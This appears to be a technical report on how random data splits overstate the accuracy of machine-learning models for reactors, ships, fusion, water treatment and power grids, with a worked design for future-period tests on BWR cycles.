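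The simulator's error is 2.7 times LPRMNet's, a lower ratio than Blue Wave had given earlier. Gruenwald (2022), in *Machine Learning Enhancement of BWR Neutron Flux Measurement and Calibration*, reported that earlier detector models cut the error by a factor of three to four over a two-year test period. In its slides for *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Calibration and Virtual Calibration in Boiling Water Reactors* (2023), Blue Wave claimed a fourfold improvement over current practice for a model with an average error of 3%, the same as LPRMNet's.

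Gruenwald also reported that the simulator's bias was 45% for new detectors, and that the model reduced this to under 1.5%. This helps explain why the simulator is so easy to improve on. Engineers know which detectors are new, so a simple correction based on past cycles might remove most of this error without a neural network.

### Sensors at a research reactor

A group with no stake in Blue Wave has tested models like SurrogateNet on unseen runs, though at a much smaller reactor. Wu and Conti (2026), in *Application of Feedforward Neural Networks for Virtual Sensor Implementation in Nuclear Reactors*, used data from a 5-megawatt research reactor in Brazil. Its operating cycles last days, not years. They trained small networks on one fault-free cycle of 64 hours, each network estimating one sensor from a few others, and then applied them to five other cycles that included sensor faults, emergency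 shutdowns and a different working schedule. The scores are average percentage errors:

| Sensor | Validation, same cycle | Five other cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Water temperature entering the decay tank | 0.33–0.54% | 0.27–0.63% |
| Water temperature in mid-pool | 0.91–1.84% | 0.81–2.6% |
| Radiation in an exhaust duct | 4.45–5.67% | 5.25–17.38% |
| Reactor power | 0.46–0.48% | 30–200% |
| Radiation at the water treatment system | 4.44–6.43% | 186–12,330% |

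The validation scores were almost no help in predicting which networks would fail. The network for reactor power had one of the best scores, but its predictions went wrong because the sensor's scale changed between the first and second test cycles. They still followed the rises and falls in power, but with a constant offset. This is a very simple form of concept drift. The largest percentage errors need some caution because a percentage error becomes very large when the true value is near zero, as reactor power is during a shutdown.

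The validation scores were also too high, for the reason given in the previous section. The readings were taken twice a minute, and Wu and Conti smoothed them with a 15-point moving average before drawing training records at random. Neighbouring records shared 14 of their 15 raw readings, so the validation set was full of near-copies of training records.

The network for the decay tank's inlet temperature stayed accurate on new cycles because it did little more than repeat the outlet sensor. When Wu and Conti shifted the outlet temperature by 10%, the network's error rose to 9.8%. The relation between the two temperatures holds in every cycle, but a backup that repeats one other sensor offers little extra protection. SurrogateNet might carry over to new cycles equally well because of its symmetric partners, but it would then have a similar weakness if both partners went wrong together.

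### Five cycles of thermal limits

The thermal limit study by Tunga and colleagues is the broadest of the BWR tests, with 11 cycles of data and five test cycles. The model corrects the offline values for the heat limit at every point in the core:

1. It takes two three-dimensional arrays from the simulator, one with the offline fraction of the limit at each point and one with the offline power.
2. Convolutional layers extract patterns from each array and combine them.
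3. An encoder compresses the result in three stages. It halves the dimensions each time and stores the positions of the largest values.
4. A decoder expands the result again, using the stored positions to restore detail, and produces a corrected array of the original shape.

Engineers mainly track the highest number in the array, called the limiting value. In each of the five runs, Tunga and colleagues set one cycle aside, trained on 70% of the remaining data and used the other 30% to select the best version. The table gives the gap between each prediction and the online limiting value, in hundredths on the scale where 1 is the limit.

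| Test cycle | Average gap, offline | Average gap, model | Largest gap, offline | Largest gap, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.44 | 0.95 | 7.37 | 3.63 |
| B | 2.88 | 0.99 | 7.39 | 3.72 |
| C | 3.93 | 1.03 | 8.81 | 4.48 |
| D | 5.14 | 1.61 | 9.17 | 3.41 |
| E (incomplete) | 4.45 | 0.81 | 8.05 | 4.01 |

The model improved on the simulator in every cycle and by both measures. The average gap fell by 72% and the largest gap by 52%. Tunga and colleagues also report a 74% fall in the mean squared error over all points in the core, which roughly halves the RMSE.

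For a designer deciding how much spare margin to leave, the largest gap matters more than the average. Covering the largest gap in all five cycles would have taken a margin of 0.092 with the offline values and 0.045 with the model, a reduction of about half rather than 72%. This is a rough estimate because the gaps are absolute values, and a designer needs margin only when the online value is higher than predicted.

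### How hard was the thermal limit test?

Tunga and colleagues held out whole cycles because a planning tool has to work on future cycles. They considered a conventional 70/20/10 split of the data but rejected it as too easy. Their choice puts the study ahead of most published work on industrial models, but it leaves no random-split score to compare with the results, so nobody can calculate how much accuracy the model lost on new cycles. The 30% of data they used for validation came from the same ten cycles as the training data, so the score on it would have provided a rough comparison with no extra work.

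Tunga and colleagues chose the simulator's power array as the second input because it performed best of several they tried. They do not say which data they used to compare the inputs. If they used the test cycles, the published errors are slightly too low.

Four of the five runs were not true forward tests because they trained on later cycles. Blue Wave's earlier slides, *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Calibration and Virtual Calibration in Boiling Water Reactors*, illustrate the problem. In a test on cycle 17 of a reactor labelled S1, the average bias fell by 72.4% and the largest bias fell from 7.4% to 3.6%. Both results match those for Cycle A. The training data for that test included cycles 18, 19 and 20 of the same reactor, and cycle 20 was the first to load a new fuel design called GNF3. The training data also included cycles from a second reactor, S2, although the 2026 study describes data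 from a single BWR and leaves combining data from several for future work. If Cycle A is that cycle 17, the network used to correct it had already been trained on fuel that the plant would not load for another three cycles.

Cycle E was the only run whose training data included no later cycles. It had the lowest average error of the five runs and the largest improvement, 82%. This is encouraging, but the cycle was incomplete, and the remaining months could have been harder to predict. Five runs is also a small sample.

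The comparison with the simulator is the study's weakest point. The simulator's offline values are uncorrected, so almost any sensible use of past cycles might improve on them. The obvious baseline is to add the average gap from earlier cycles to every offline value. Designers don't rely on this correction because the gap drifts, but the network is also imperfect, so it would be more useful to know how much better the network is than this baseline.

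The table allows a rough comparison between the network and a simpler correction, in which a designer adjusts each cycle by the average gap in the other four. This assumes that the online value is always on the same side of the offline one. For Cycle A, the correction would be 4.10, the average of 2.88, 3.93, 5.14 and 4.45. The true average gap was 3.44, so the average error after the correction would be at least 0.66. Over all five cycles, this minimum averages 0.83, compared with the network's average error of 1.08. By the same reasoning, the minimum for the largest error ranges from 3.2 to 5.5 across the cycles, compared with 3.4 to 4.5 for the network.

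The constant's real errors would be higher than these minimums, perhaps much higher, because of the drift. If the gap changed sign during a cycle, the constant could make the errors worse. But the published figures do not rule out that the constant would achieve a good part of the 72%. Tunga and colleagues could test this with a few lines of code and the data they already have.

### When the answer key is wrong

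The online values are also imperfect, in part because they depend on detectors that crews recalibrate with the movable probe only every couple of months. Plant software aligns each probe trace with the core's geometry, and it sometimes shifts a trace too far. Gruenwald examined 645 traces from 15 probe runs and found 31 with unusually large shifts, 13 of them from one run in September 2021. A bad run could distort the online values for weeks, until the next run.

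According to *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Calibration and Virtual Calibration in Boiling Water Reactors*, some disagreements between the model and the online values began when operators moved a control rod and disappeared after the next probe run. In one case the online value rose to 0.975, close enough to the limit that the operators faced a cut in power, while the model predicted about 0.92. Blue Wave identified seven suspect detectors. Ignoring them lowered the online value to 0.955, and recalibrating with the probe brought it to 0.92.

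If the days before the recalibration had been in a test set, they would have counted as a model error of about 0.055, larger than any error the model made on the five test cycles. Testing against online values can therefore count a correct prediction as an error. It can also give a model a better score for reproducing faults that its training data shares with the test data. However, the company selected this case, and there may be others in which the model was wrong and the detectors were right.

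Blue Wave was considering excluding suspect periods from its training data, which is reasonable if the probe traces independently show a fault. Filtering the test data the same way would be riskier, because removing periods in which the model and the detectors disagree improves the score regardless of which was wrong.

### Moisture in the steam

Models of moisture carryover have the longest record of use. Moisture carryover is the water droplets that get past a BWR's separators and dryers and reach the turbine with the steam. The droplets erode valves and turbine parts and carry radioactive cobalt into areas where people work. According to Gruenwald and colleagues, turbine erosion accelerates when moisture reaches 0.10%.

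Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed the model with Blue Wave and Constellation, then called Exelon Generation. They used a small network with few inputs rather than a deep network. Wang, Longman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine-Learning Analysis of Moisture Carryover in Boiling Water Reactors*, started with 6,876 values for each state of the core, nine per fuel assembly. They used physical reasoning to select two of the nine, the proportion of steam in the flow and the speed of the liquid, then reduced the number of inputs further by grouping assemblies that behaved alike. According to Argonne's *BWR Moisture Carryover*, a network with just two neurons in its hidden layer gave the best balance between accuracy and generalisation.

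Argonne then predicted each of six cycles with a model trained on the other five. Most predictions were within the experimental error of the moisture measurements, and they improved significantly on the utility's previous model. This comparison is more informative than the one in the thermal limit study because the baseline was an actual forecasting method.

Wang, Gruenwald and colleagues (2021), in *Moisture-carryover performance optimization using physics-constrained machine learning*, reported an MSE of 9.69 × 10⁻⁵ on an unseen cycle. If the unit is percent moisture, the RMSE is about 0.01 percentage points. They found that this error was also in line with the measurement uncertainty. However, this was the best result from several networks, so it probably overstates the model's accuracy somewhat.

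Wang (2023), in *Data-Driven Control in the Existing Fleet*, also presented a blind test on a new cycle, which is closer to the real task than holding out past cycles in turn. Wang showed the result as a graph without a summary statistic, so it is hard to compare with the other scores. Wang also cautioned that a machine-learning model can only interpolate between its training points, and that extrapolation is unreliable.

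Results from deployment are more useful here than a test on another held-out cycle. Gruenwald and colleagues report that the model's average error at one station was 0.018 percentage points in the three years after its first deployment. They report similar accuracy at ten more BWRs. If the units are the same, that error is nearly twice the RMSE from the 2021 study but still small compared with the 0.10% threshold.

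During that period the model was also used under unplanned conditions. A fuel defect in 2019 forced one plant to keep two control rods fully inserted until the end of the cycle, and moisture jumped from 0.05% to 0.4%. Gruenwald and colleagues say that the model predicted the jump, and that the plant used the model to find an operating strategy that avoided a mid-cycle shutdown, which would have cost more than $6 million.

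Gruenwald and colleagues calculated these predictions from data collected as each cycle ran, so the model's inputs included the actual power and rod positions. A designer who runs the model a year before start-up has only the planned values, and any departure from the plan adds to the error. The three-year figure is therefore good evidence that the model predicts moisture accurately when the core conditions are known, but weaker evidence that the forecasts designers use to decide how much fuel to buy are accurate.

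EPRI, the power industry's own research institute, was fairly cautious. Its *Improving Moisture Carryover Predictions Using a Neural Network Model* (2020) advises that a plant needs data from at least three past cycles, or about six years, to build such a model. It warns that later changes in operation could take the plant outside the range in which the model works, and that simulators from different fuel vendors may produce inconsistent inputs. To handle changes in operation, it recommends retraining the model repeatedly. That is sensible, but it complicates any record of accuracy in service, because different versions of the model may have made the earlier and later predictions.

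### Commercial use

Blue Wave and Constellation began working together in 2017, and in February 2022 they signed an agreement covering the moisture and criticality tools for all of Constellation's BWRs. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Blue Wave has since deployed tools at the Peach Bottom and Limerick plants as part of a $6 million project supported by the Department of Energy. In 2023, Blue Wave flagged detectors at Limerick's second reactor that it suspected were out of calibration. The operators took them offline, and the next calibration confirmed that their readings had been wrong. Blue Wave estimates that its tools save Constellation more than $1.6 million per reactor each year. Blue Wave AI Labs (2024) announced in March that Constellation was adopting another tool across its BWR fleet.

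Tunga and colleagues write that the results of the thermal limit study enabled the commercial deployment of "a variant" of the model, so the published errors are for a related model, not the product itself. Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* (2025), which reports a prize for Blue Wave and the utilities Constellation and Southern Nuclear, puts the average bias of Blue Wave's thermal limit tool below 0.75% for key metrics. The average error was higher in all five of the study's test cycles, with a low of 0.81 and a mean of 1.08. The commercial version may be more accurate, or the company may have measured something different.

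Engineers from Constellation have also begun to present results. The programme for *Artificial Intelligence*, an American Nuclear Society conference session in July 2025, lists one paper on thermal limit bias and one on moisture carryover. Both have first authors from Constellation and co-authors from Blue Wave. The proceedings of the same conference include a paper by Blue Wave staff, with Oktavian as first author, that compares machine-learning and deterministic methods for thermal limits. Another paper, in an American Nuclear Society session, extends the thermal limit method to several reactors, which the 2026 study still describes as future work.

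Constellation could provide evidence that the held-out cycles can't. Its designers have been running these tools before each refuelling, and some of the cycles they planned have since finished. Comparing the forecasts they saved before start-up with later detector readings would test how well the models predict cycles that have not yet run, from the planned inputs that a designer has to use.

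## How large is the gap in other infrastructure?

Only one of the reactor studies scored the same network on both a random split and an unseen cycle, and the network's RMSE was 3.6 times as large on the unseen cycle. Several studies from 2026 made similar comparisons for ships, fusion experiments, water treatment and the electricity grid. Their ratios range from less than 1 to almost 11, and both extremes come from the same ship.

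### Fuel use on an icebreaker

In August 2026, Chittamuru and colleagues compared ways to predict fuel use on the CCGS Sir Wilfrid Laurier, a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker. Its sensors logged data every second from August 2024 to June 2025. The researchers kept only the records in which the ship was cruising steadily at 7 knots or more, roughly 3.88 million in total, or about 45 days of data. All the records come from after a 2024 refit that replaced the main engines, so the ship had the same engines throughout.

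The models estimate the total fuel flow to the three main engines from the ship's speed, the wind, the waves and the draft (how deep the hull sits in the water). Four of the six models are linear: ordinary regression, plus ridge, lasso and elastic net, which add a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. The other two, random forest and XGBoost, are tree-based. The inputs exclude engine speed and thrust because these nearly determine the fuel flow and aren't known before a voyage.

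They also fitted a simple physics formula as a baseline. A hull's resistance rises with roughly the square of speed, and power is resistance times speed, so fuel use should rise with roughly the cube:

fuel flow = 0.2184v³ + 402.97d − 2118.97

Here v is the speed in knots, d is the average draft in metres, and the result is in litres per hour. At 12 knots with a draft of 6 metres, the formula gives 676 litres per hour. It does not account for the weather.

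The random split put 80% of the records in the training set and 20% in the test set. The chronological split used the earliest 80% for training and the latest 20%, about nine days of cruising, for testing. All six models used their default settings.

| Model | R², random | RMSE, random | R², chronological | RMSE, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.99 | 17.4 | −0.36 | 187.8 |
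| XGBoost | 0.98 | 23.1 | −0.10 | 169.0 |
| Ordinary regression | 0.80 | 77.2 | 0.84 | 65.0 |
| Ridge | 0.80 | 77.2 | 0.84 | 65.0 |
| Lasso | 0.79 | 79.1 | 0.82 | 68.4 |
| Elastic net | 0.71 | 92.8 | 0.72 | 85.8 |
| Physics formula | – | – | 0.71 | 86.1 |

Random forest went from first place to last, and its error became almost 11 times as large. The standard deviation of fuel flow, inferred from the scores, was about 161 litres per hour in the latest records and 172 in the random test set, so lower variability in the test period does not explain the change in R².

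Repeating the random split would not have exposed the problem. Chittamuru and colleagues drew ten random splits, and the standard deviation of each model's test RMSE was below 0.08 litres per hour. Agreement between random splits shows only that the test set is large. Of the eleven earlier studies of high-frequency ship data in their review, eight used only random splits. One of these, on an oil tanker, reported an R² of 0.998 from just over four days of records taken once a second.

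### Why the ranking reversed

Chittamuru and colleagues give two reasons for the tree models' failure. The first is that a tree predicts averages of outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict a value outside the range of those outcomes. The second is that draft, one of the three most influential inputs for both tree models, took several values in the training period but stayed at 5.995 metres throughout the test period.

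Draft probably matters more. In the test period, fuel flow ranged from about 230 to 1,150 litres per hour, but most of the random forest's predictions fell between 445 and 845. Fuel flow in the training data had a standard deviation of about 174. If all the training values had been between 445 and 845, nearly all of them would have had to be close to one of those two limits to produce a standard deviation that large. The forest was therefore almost certainly trained on flows below and above that range, but still failed to predict them.

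A ship's draft changes mainly in port, so it can partly identify a voyage, much as a detailed description of the core can identify a reactor cycle. A tree that splits on draft may therefore be separating voyages, each with its own route and weather. In the test period, every record then falls on the same side of each such split, and the prediction reflects what happened on past voyages with a similar load. A linear model is less vulnerable because a constant draft adds the same amount to every prediction, and the prediction still depends mostly on speed.

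The linear models' errors probably fell because the latest period was easier for them, with one source of variation missing. Penalties do not explain the drop, since ordinary regression has no penalty and scored the same as ridge. Tuning ridge always selected the largest penalty available, but even that penalty has almost no effect with millions of records.

Default settings account for part of the tree models' sharp drop in accuracy. The researchers also tuned the models using three validation methods that kept the data in time order. XGBoost's R² on the latest records rose to 0.69 when each validation period came after its training data, but was only 0.00 when they used consecutive blocks and included later data in training. The method that worked best for XGBoost, however, gave random forest its lowest tuned score, 0.37.

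On the period after the training data, the physics formula, which has only three coefficients, had a lower RMSE than the best tuned tree model (86 versus 90), though the two put almost the same share of predictions within 15% of the true value. The formula did clearly worse than ridge. Its R² on the training data was 0.75, so it would probably have scored about that on a random split, and few developers would have chosen it over a model that scored 0.99.

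Ridge's advantage over the trees is less certain than the study's significance tests suggest. Chittamuru and colleagues divided the test period into 100 blocks and found that ridge had a significantly lower error in all 18 comparisons with tuned tree models. But each block covers only about two hours, and the same weather often lasts longer, so neighbouring blocks are not independent. All 100 blocks also share one draft. The tests therefore establish ridge's advantage only for this period.

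The studies that Chittamuru and colleagues reviewed include a counterexample. Lang and colleagues trained models on five years of records from a chemical tanker, and XGBoost did best on three complete unseen voyages, ahead of a physics-based model. Chittamuru and colleagues accept that data from more ships, seasons and loads might narrow or reverse the gap they found.

### What a planner knows before departure

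The scores above use speed over ground, which a planner can choose in advance. Hull resistance depends on speed through the water, which differs because of currents, and the crew can measure it only at sea. About 83% of ridge's predictions were within 15% of the true fuel flow with speed over ground, compared with 90% with speed through the water. A planner should therefore expect errors above 15% more often than a crew running the model on board.

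Even 83% may be optimistic, because the wind data came from the ship's instruments and the wave data from a reconstruction of past weather. A planner would have only forecasts of both, much as a core designer has only planned values to give the BWR moisture models.

### Fusion experiments

A tokamak is a machine that uses magnetic fields to confine a plasma at more than 100 million degrees. MAST, a British tokamak that ran from 1999 to 2013, operated in "shots" of two or three seconds, grouped into experimental campaigns. *TOKAMARK* (Rousseau, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 14 prediction tasks built from 11,573 shots in MAST's last five campaigns.

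The benchmark has two data splits. The random split assigns whole shots randomly, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. The temporal split holds out the last two campaigns as the test set. Even the random split is stricter than the icebreaker's, because it keeps all moments from a shot in the same set. But it still trains on shots from every campaign, so a model can learn each campaign's peculiarities.

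Rousseau and colleagues tested two convolutional neural networks. The second adds an LSTM, which processes its inputs in time order and carries information forward. The scores are errors divided by the signal's standard deviation, so lower is better. The last column gives the error of always predicting the average.

| Tasks | CNN, random | CNN, later campaigns | CNN+LSTM, random | CNN+LSTM, later campaigns | Average, later campaigns |
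|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma shape | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Short-term magnetic behaviour | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Temperature and density profiles | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Long-range instability forecasts | 0.37 | 1.42 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Both networks did far better than the average on random shots. On the later campaigns, both did worse than the average at forecasting instabilities, and the LSTM version also did slightly worse than it on the profiles.

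The largest failures were in forecasting soft X-rays, which help reveal a sudden loss of heat from the plasma. Repeating the last measured value gave an error of 0.32 on random shots and 0.16 on the later campaigns, so by this measure the later signal was easier to forecast. But the networks' errors rose from 0.23–0.28 on random shots to 1.10–3.06 on the later campaigns. The worst result came from a network that also received laser measurements of the plasma's temperature and density. These extra inputs made almost no difference to its score on random shots, but nearly tripled its error on the later campaigns.

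When forecasting temperature and density profiles 50 milliseconds ahead, the networks scored about the same on later campaigns (0.38 and 0.36) as on random shots (0.40 and 0.37). They had 22% fewer training shots in the temporal split, so a smaller training set does not necessarily cause a large loss. These networks and the X-ray networks both received recent values of the signal they had to forecast, so the difference between their results may lie in the instruments.

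Rousseau and colleagues suspect that staff recalibrated or adjusted sensors between campaigns, but they did not test this. Bad data could also be a cause. The benchmark's summary gives a standard deviation of 0.02 for one soft X-ray camera and about 2 × 10²⁷ for the other, which suggests inconsistent units or faulty values. Until someone checks the X-ray data, these scores are weak evidence about how plasma behaviour changes between campaigns, though they do show that a random split can hide a problem of this size.

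### Water treatment

Reverse osmosis plants purify water by forcing it through membranes that hold back salt. Es Sellami, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Aware Digital-Twin Readiness for Two-Stage Reverse Osmosis*, used daily records from a full-scale drinking-water plant. They had 476 records from June 2022 to November 2023, and another 55 from April and May 2024. The models predicted the flow of water leaving the second stage and its conductivity, which indicates how much salt remains. Random forest scored as follows:

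| | Random split | Latest 20% of 2022–23 | April–May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, R² | 0.88 | 0.04 | −1.17 |
| Flow, RMSE (m³/h) | 8.5 | 8.2 | 11.1 |
| Conductivity, R² | 0.83 | 0.12 | −0.92 |
| Conductivity, RMSE (µS/cm) | 63 | 86 | 219 |

For flow, R² fell from 0.88 to 0.04, although the RMSE also went down slightly. The scores imply that the flow's standard deviation was about 24 m³/h in the random test set and only 8 m³/h in the latest 20% of the data. The model was about as accurate as before, but the flow varied so little in the later period that predicting the average would have done almost as well.

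Predictions of conductivity did get worse. By spring 2024 the RMSE was 3.5 times the random-split figure, even though conductivity varied about as much as in the random test set. The error of 219 is also large compared with the plant's historical median conductivity of 359. However, the 2024 score is based on only 46 measurements. The models had no data on water temperature, detailed feed chemistry or membrane age, and a change in any of these could shift the result for months. The researchers found changes in feed pressure and several other quantities but could not establish the physical causes.

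### Power cuts

*Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models* (Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok, 2026) trained XGBoost to predict power cuts in each county of the US East Coast from weather data. It used 28 dates between 2018 and 2023 with unusually widespread cuts. A random split puts some counties from a storm in the training set and others in the test set. The stricter test held out a whole date, but the model also trained on later storms, so it was not a forward test.

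With standard weather inputs, the average error in the predicted share of customers affected rose from 6.0 to 7.8 percentage points. When the model predicted the number of customers instead, the error rose from 1,807 to 2,766. Holding out a whole state raised the error in the share only from 6.0 to 6.1 points. Information from other counties in the same storm therefore helped the model predict the share much more than information about the same state on other dates.

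Essus and colleagues also tried replacing the weather inputs with 2,560 numbers from Prithvi WxC, a large weather model from NASA and IBM. Of the input sets tested, this one had the lowest error on random splits (5.5 points) and the highest on unseen dates (8.8 points). A developer who chose inputs by their random-split error would have picked the set that performed worst on unseen dates.

The study concludes that the models often fail to beat a simple baseline on unseen events. However, that baseline, like the one in R², predicts the average of the test event itself, and nobody knows that average when a storm arrives. For hurricanes, the models that predicted the share of customers beat even this baseline, so their predictions may be more useful than the study's overall conclusion suggests.

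### A smaller average gap

The gap is sometimes small. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared random and forward tests on 14 datasets with dated records, using equal-sized training sets. It measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Random splits inflated the AUC by only 0.023 on average, and by 0.03 for data from an electricity market.

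The choice of score may explain some of the difference from the other studies. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it doesn't change if a model's predictions for a new period are all too high by the same amount, though the RMSE could be very poor. A small gap in AUC is therefore more reassuring for someone deciding which pumps to inspect first than for someone who needs to know a thermal limit to within 0.01.

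### What governs the size of the gap

Dividing the error on the later or unseen period by the error on the random split puts most of these results on a common scale:

| Prediction | Data | Model | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icebreaker fuel flow | every second | random forest | 10.8 |
| Icebreaker fuel flow | every second | XGBoost | 7.3 |
| Icebreaker fuel flow | every second | ridge | 0.8 |
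| Fusion instabilities | shots of 2–3 seconds | CNN | 3.8 |
| Water conductivity, late 2023 | daily | random forest | 1.4 |
| Water conductivity, spring 2024 | daily | random forest | 3.5 |
| Water flow, late 2023 | daily | random forest | 1.0 |
| Share of customers without power | daily | XGBoost | 1.3 |

**Sampling rate** mainly affects the random-split error. Faster sampling lowers this error because test records then have closer neighbours in the training data. The icebreaker's high ratios and the lower ratio for water conductivity in late 2023 fit this. Summarising readings over a moving window has a similar effect, as with the smoothed sensor data from the Brazilian research reactor. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data for detecting attacks on industrial control systems, cites experiments in which the gap grew with the correlation between neighbouring records and with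 the length of the window.

These datasets differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of sampling rate. A better experiment would keep one icebreaker record per hour, about 1,080 in total, and repeat both splits. If sampling rate is the main cause, random forest's random-split score should fall sharply while its chronological score changes much less.

**Model flexibility** affects how much a model can gain from those neighbours. *Methodological Pitfalls in Predicting Ship Turnaround Time at Brazilian Ports* (2026) re-examined a study in which random forest had an R² of 0.83 and ridge only 0.56. With the same inputs, random forest scored 0.82 when the data were split by row but 0.20 when all rows from one ship's stay in port were kept together. Some inputs could identify a particular stay, and trees can combine them more freely than a linear model can. Neither split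 tested the model on later data, so the drop shows the effect of leakage without any change over time.

Flexible models do not always gain much from a random split. At the water plant, ridge regression and random forest had almost the same R² for flow on the random split (0.86 and 0.88). With only a few hundred daily records and eight inputs, the forest had less to memorise.

**Changes in equipment or environment** mainly affect the error on the later period. The changes need not be large. The icebreaker kept the same engines, and a constant draft was enough to cause problems. They also affect some predictions more than others, as the soft X-rays and temperature profiles show. The power-cut models did best on hurricanes, perhaps because hurricanes cause damage in similar ways each time.

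A developer can estimate the effects of sampling rate and model flexibility from past records, by thinning the data or trying a simpler model. The size of the next change is much harder to estimate. At the water plant, a forward test at the end of 2023 gave a conductivity error of 86. The following spring, the error was 219, even though the researchers had retrained the model on all the earlier data.

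## How is a sound future-period test built?

Suppose a BWR has records from 11 complete cycles, and its engineers want a model that predicts the thermal limit bias in cycle 12. They can't test it on cycle 12 yet, but they can build the model using only the information available before an earlier cycle began, then score it on that cycle.

### Four rounds on eleven cycles

The unit of the test is the cycle, so all of a cycle's records go into the same part of the data. Eleven cycles allow four rounds:

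| Round | Train | Select the model | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cycles 1–6 | cycle 7 | **cycle 8** |
| 2 | cycles 1–7 | cycle 8 | **cycle 9** |
| 3 | cycles 1–8 | cycle 9 | **cycle 10** |
| 4 | cycles 1–9 | cycle 10 | **cycle 11** |

In each round, the engineers do the following:

1. Set a cutoff date, the day on which the plant would have needed the forecast, and remove all later records.
2. Choose the inputs and calculate their scaling from the training cycles alone.
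3. Train several candidate models and compare them on the selection cycle.
4. Refit the best one on all the data up to the cutoff, if the plant would do this in practice.
5. Save the model and the baselines, and change nothing from then on.
6. Open the test cycle and score everything once.

Cycle 8 is the test cycle in round 1 and the selection cycle in round 2. This reuse is fair because engineers planning cycle 9 would already know how the model had done on cycle 8. *Incremental Evaluation and Training in Relational Deep Learning* (2026) used a similar arrangement for models of linked database tables. It trained each model on data up to a date, selected the best version on the next stretch, and found that scores generally declined on later data.

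Starting with six training cycles is a compromise. Starting with three, the minimum EPRI advises for a moisture model, would let the engineers test on seven cycles instead of four. But the early scores would then come from models trained on very few cycles, whereas the model for cycle 12 will be trained on ten or eleven.

Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves that no forward test can escape this trade-off. Let α be the share of the whole record in the smallest training set, and β the share that the test sets cover between them. If the earliest test record is number p out of T, its model can train on at most the p − 1 records before it, so α ≤ (p − 1)/T. Every test record is number p or later, so β ≤ (T − p + 1)/T. Adding the two gives

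α + β ≤ 1

If the cycles are equally long, the four-round plan has α = 6/11 and β = 4/11. The remaining 1/11 is cycle 7, which round 1 uses for selection. A leave-one-cycle-out test has α = 10/11 and β = 1. This is far above the limit, which is possible only because most of the test's models train on cycles later than the one they are tested on.

### What the plant knew at the time

The cutoff date is often earlier than the end of the previous cycle. If engineers settle the design of cycle 8 nine months before start-up, records from those nine months, including the last part of cycle 7, should not be used for training or selection, because the designers would not have had them.

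Even without a planning delay, some records near the boundary between training and test data must be removed, partly because some inputs are calculated from several readings. If an input is a 15-point moving average, the first test records share raw readings with the last training records unless 14 records between them are removed. A refuelling outage normally provides a wide enough gap, but only if the software accounts for dates when it calculates the average. A moving average over consecutive rows of a table will combine readings from before and after the outage, mixing two cycles.

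The other reason is that some outcomes take time to become known. Suppose the model predicts the largest bias over the next 30 days. The outcome for a record from ten days before the boundary then depends partly on the test period. Li's rule is to use a training record only if its outcome was already known on the day of the prediction.

The inputs need the same check. Before start-up, a core designer has only the planned rod positions and projected power, so the test should use the plan as it stood then rather than the values the plant later recorded. Many plants may not have kept those plans. Their engineers can still test with recorded values, as in the moisture studies, but the score will describe a model that is given the actual operating conditions in advance. Saving the plan for every new cycle takes almost no effort and solves the problem for later tests.

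Scaling the inputs can also leak information from the future period into model development. Developers usually scale each input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose thermal power averaged 100% with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every past cycle, and an uprate raises it to 105% in cycle 8. Scaled with past data, the new value is (105 − 100)/0.5 = 10, which clearly shows that the model is operating far outside the data it was trained on. If the developer includes cycle 8 when calculating the mean and standard deviation, the same value becomes about 2.5, which looks only mildly unusual.

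Data cleaning has the same weakness. In *Verification and Validation of Developed Short-Term Forecasting Models*, Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) forecast pump temperatures, water flow and other quantities at three US nuclear plants. They filled in missing readings from the nearest neighbours and replaced outliers using a median filter 51 hours wide. Such filters are usually centred, so a cleaned value can depend on readings from the following day, which a model in service would not have. They also scaled each data set and chose its inputs before making any predictions. If they used all the records for this, every test fold in their ten-fold cross-validation influenced how the inputs were scaled and chosen. The effect was probably small because there were so few candidate inputs, but it can be large when a developer picks a handful from thousands.

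Walker and colleagues also noticed that the BWR's average output differed by 0.5–1% between refuelling cycles, and that models trained on cycles with similar output did worse on a cycle with a different output. They therefore made the training data more diverse. This helps if the next cycle resembles a past one. But the mixed test set then contains no power level that is missing from the training data, so its results no longer show how the model performs at a new level.

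### Refitting and freezing the model

The model selected in round 1 has so far been trained only on cycles 1 to 6. The engineers could test it as it is, or keep its settings and refit it on cycles 1 to 7.

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, give a reason to refit. They split past data between training and validation in different ways and always tested on later data. Moving the training data closer to the test period improved scores by an average of 1.62% across three types of model. Making the time gap between training and validation more like the gap between training and test added another 0.59%. Refitting does both here, because it shortens the gap between training and test from two cycles to one, which matches the gap between training and validation.

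One of Cai and Ye's results seems to contradict the earlier warning about random validation. When they chose the validation records at random from the past data, the models did 2.17% better on the future test than when they kept the newest data for validation, probably because a random choice leaves most of the newest records in the training set. However, the spread between runs also rose by 154% on average. Their own solution was to train on the newest data and validate on the oldest, which gave the same improvement with a 17% rise in the spread. For a reactor, that would mean validating on cycle 1. This depends on the data changing at a fairly even rate in both directions, which is doubtful if cycle 1 had different fuel and instruments. Selecting a model on cycle 7 and then refitting it is safer.

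If the developers stopped training when the error on cycle 7 was lowest, they can't choose the stopping point that way when they refit with cycle 7 included, because they no longer have a held-out cycle. The usual solution is to record how many passes through the data the best version took and use the same number for the refit. If the cutoff falls nine months before start-up, the refit can use only the cycle 7 data that existed by then.

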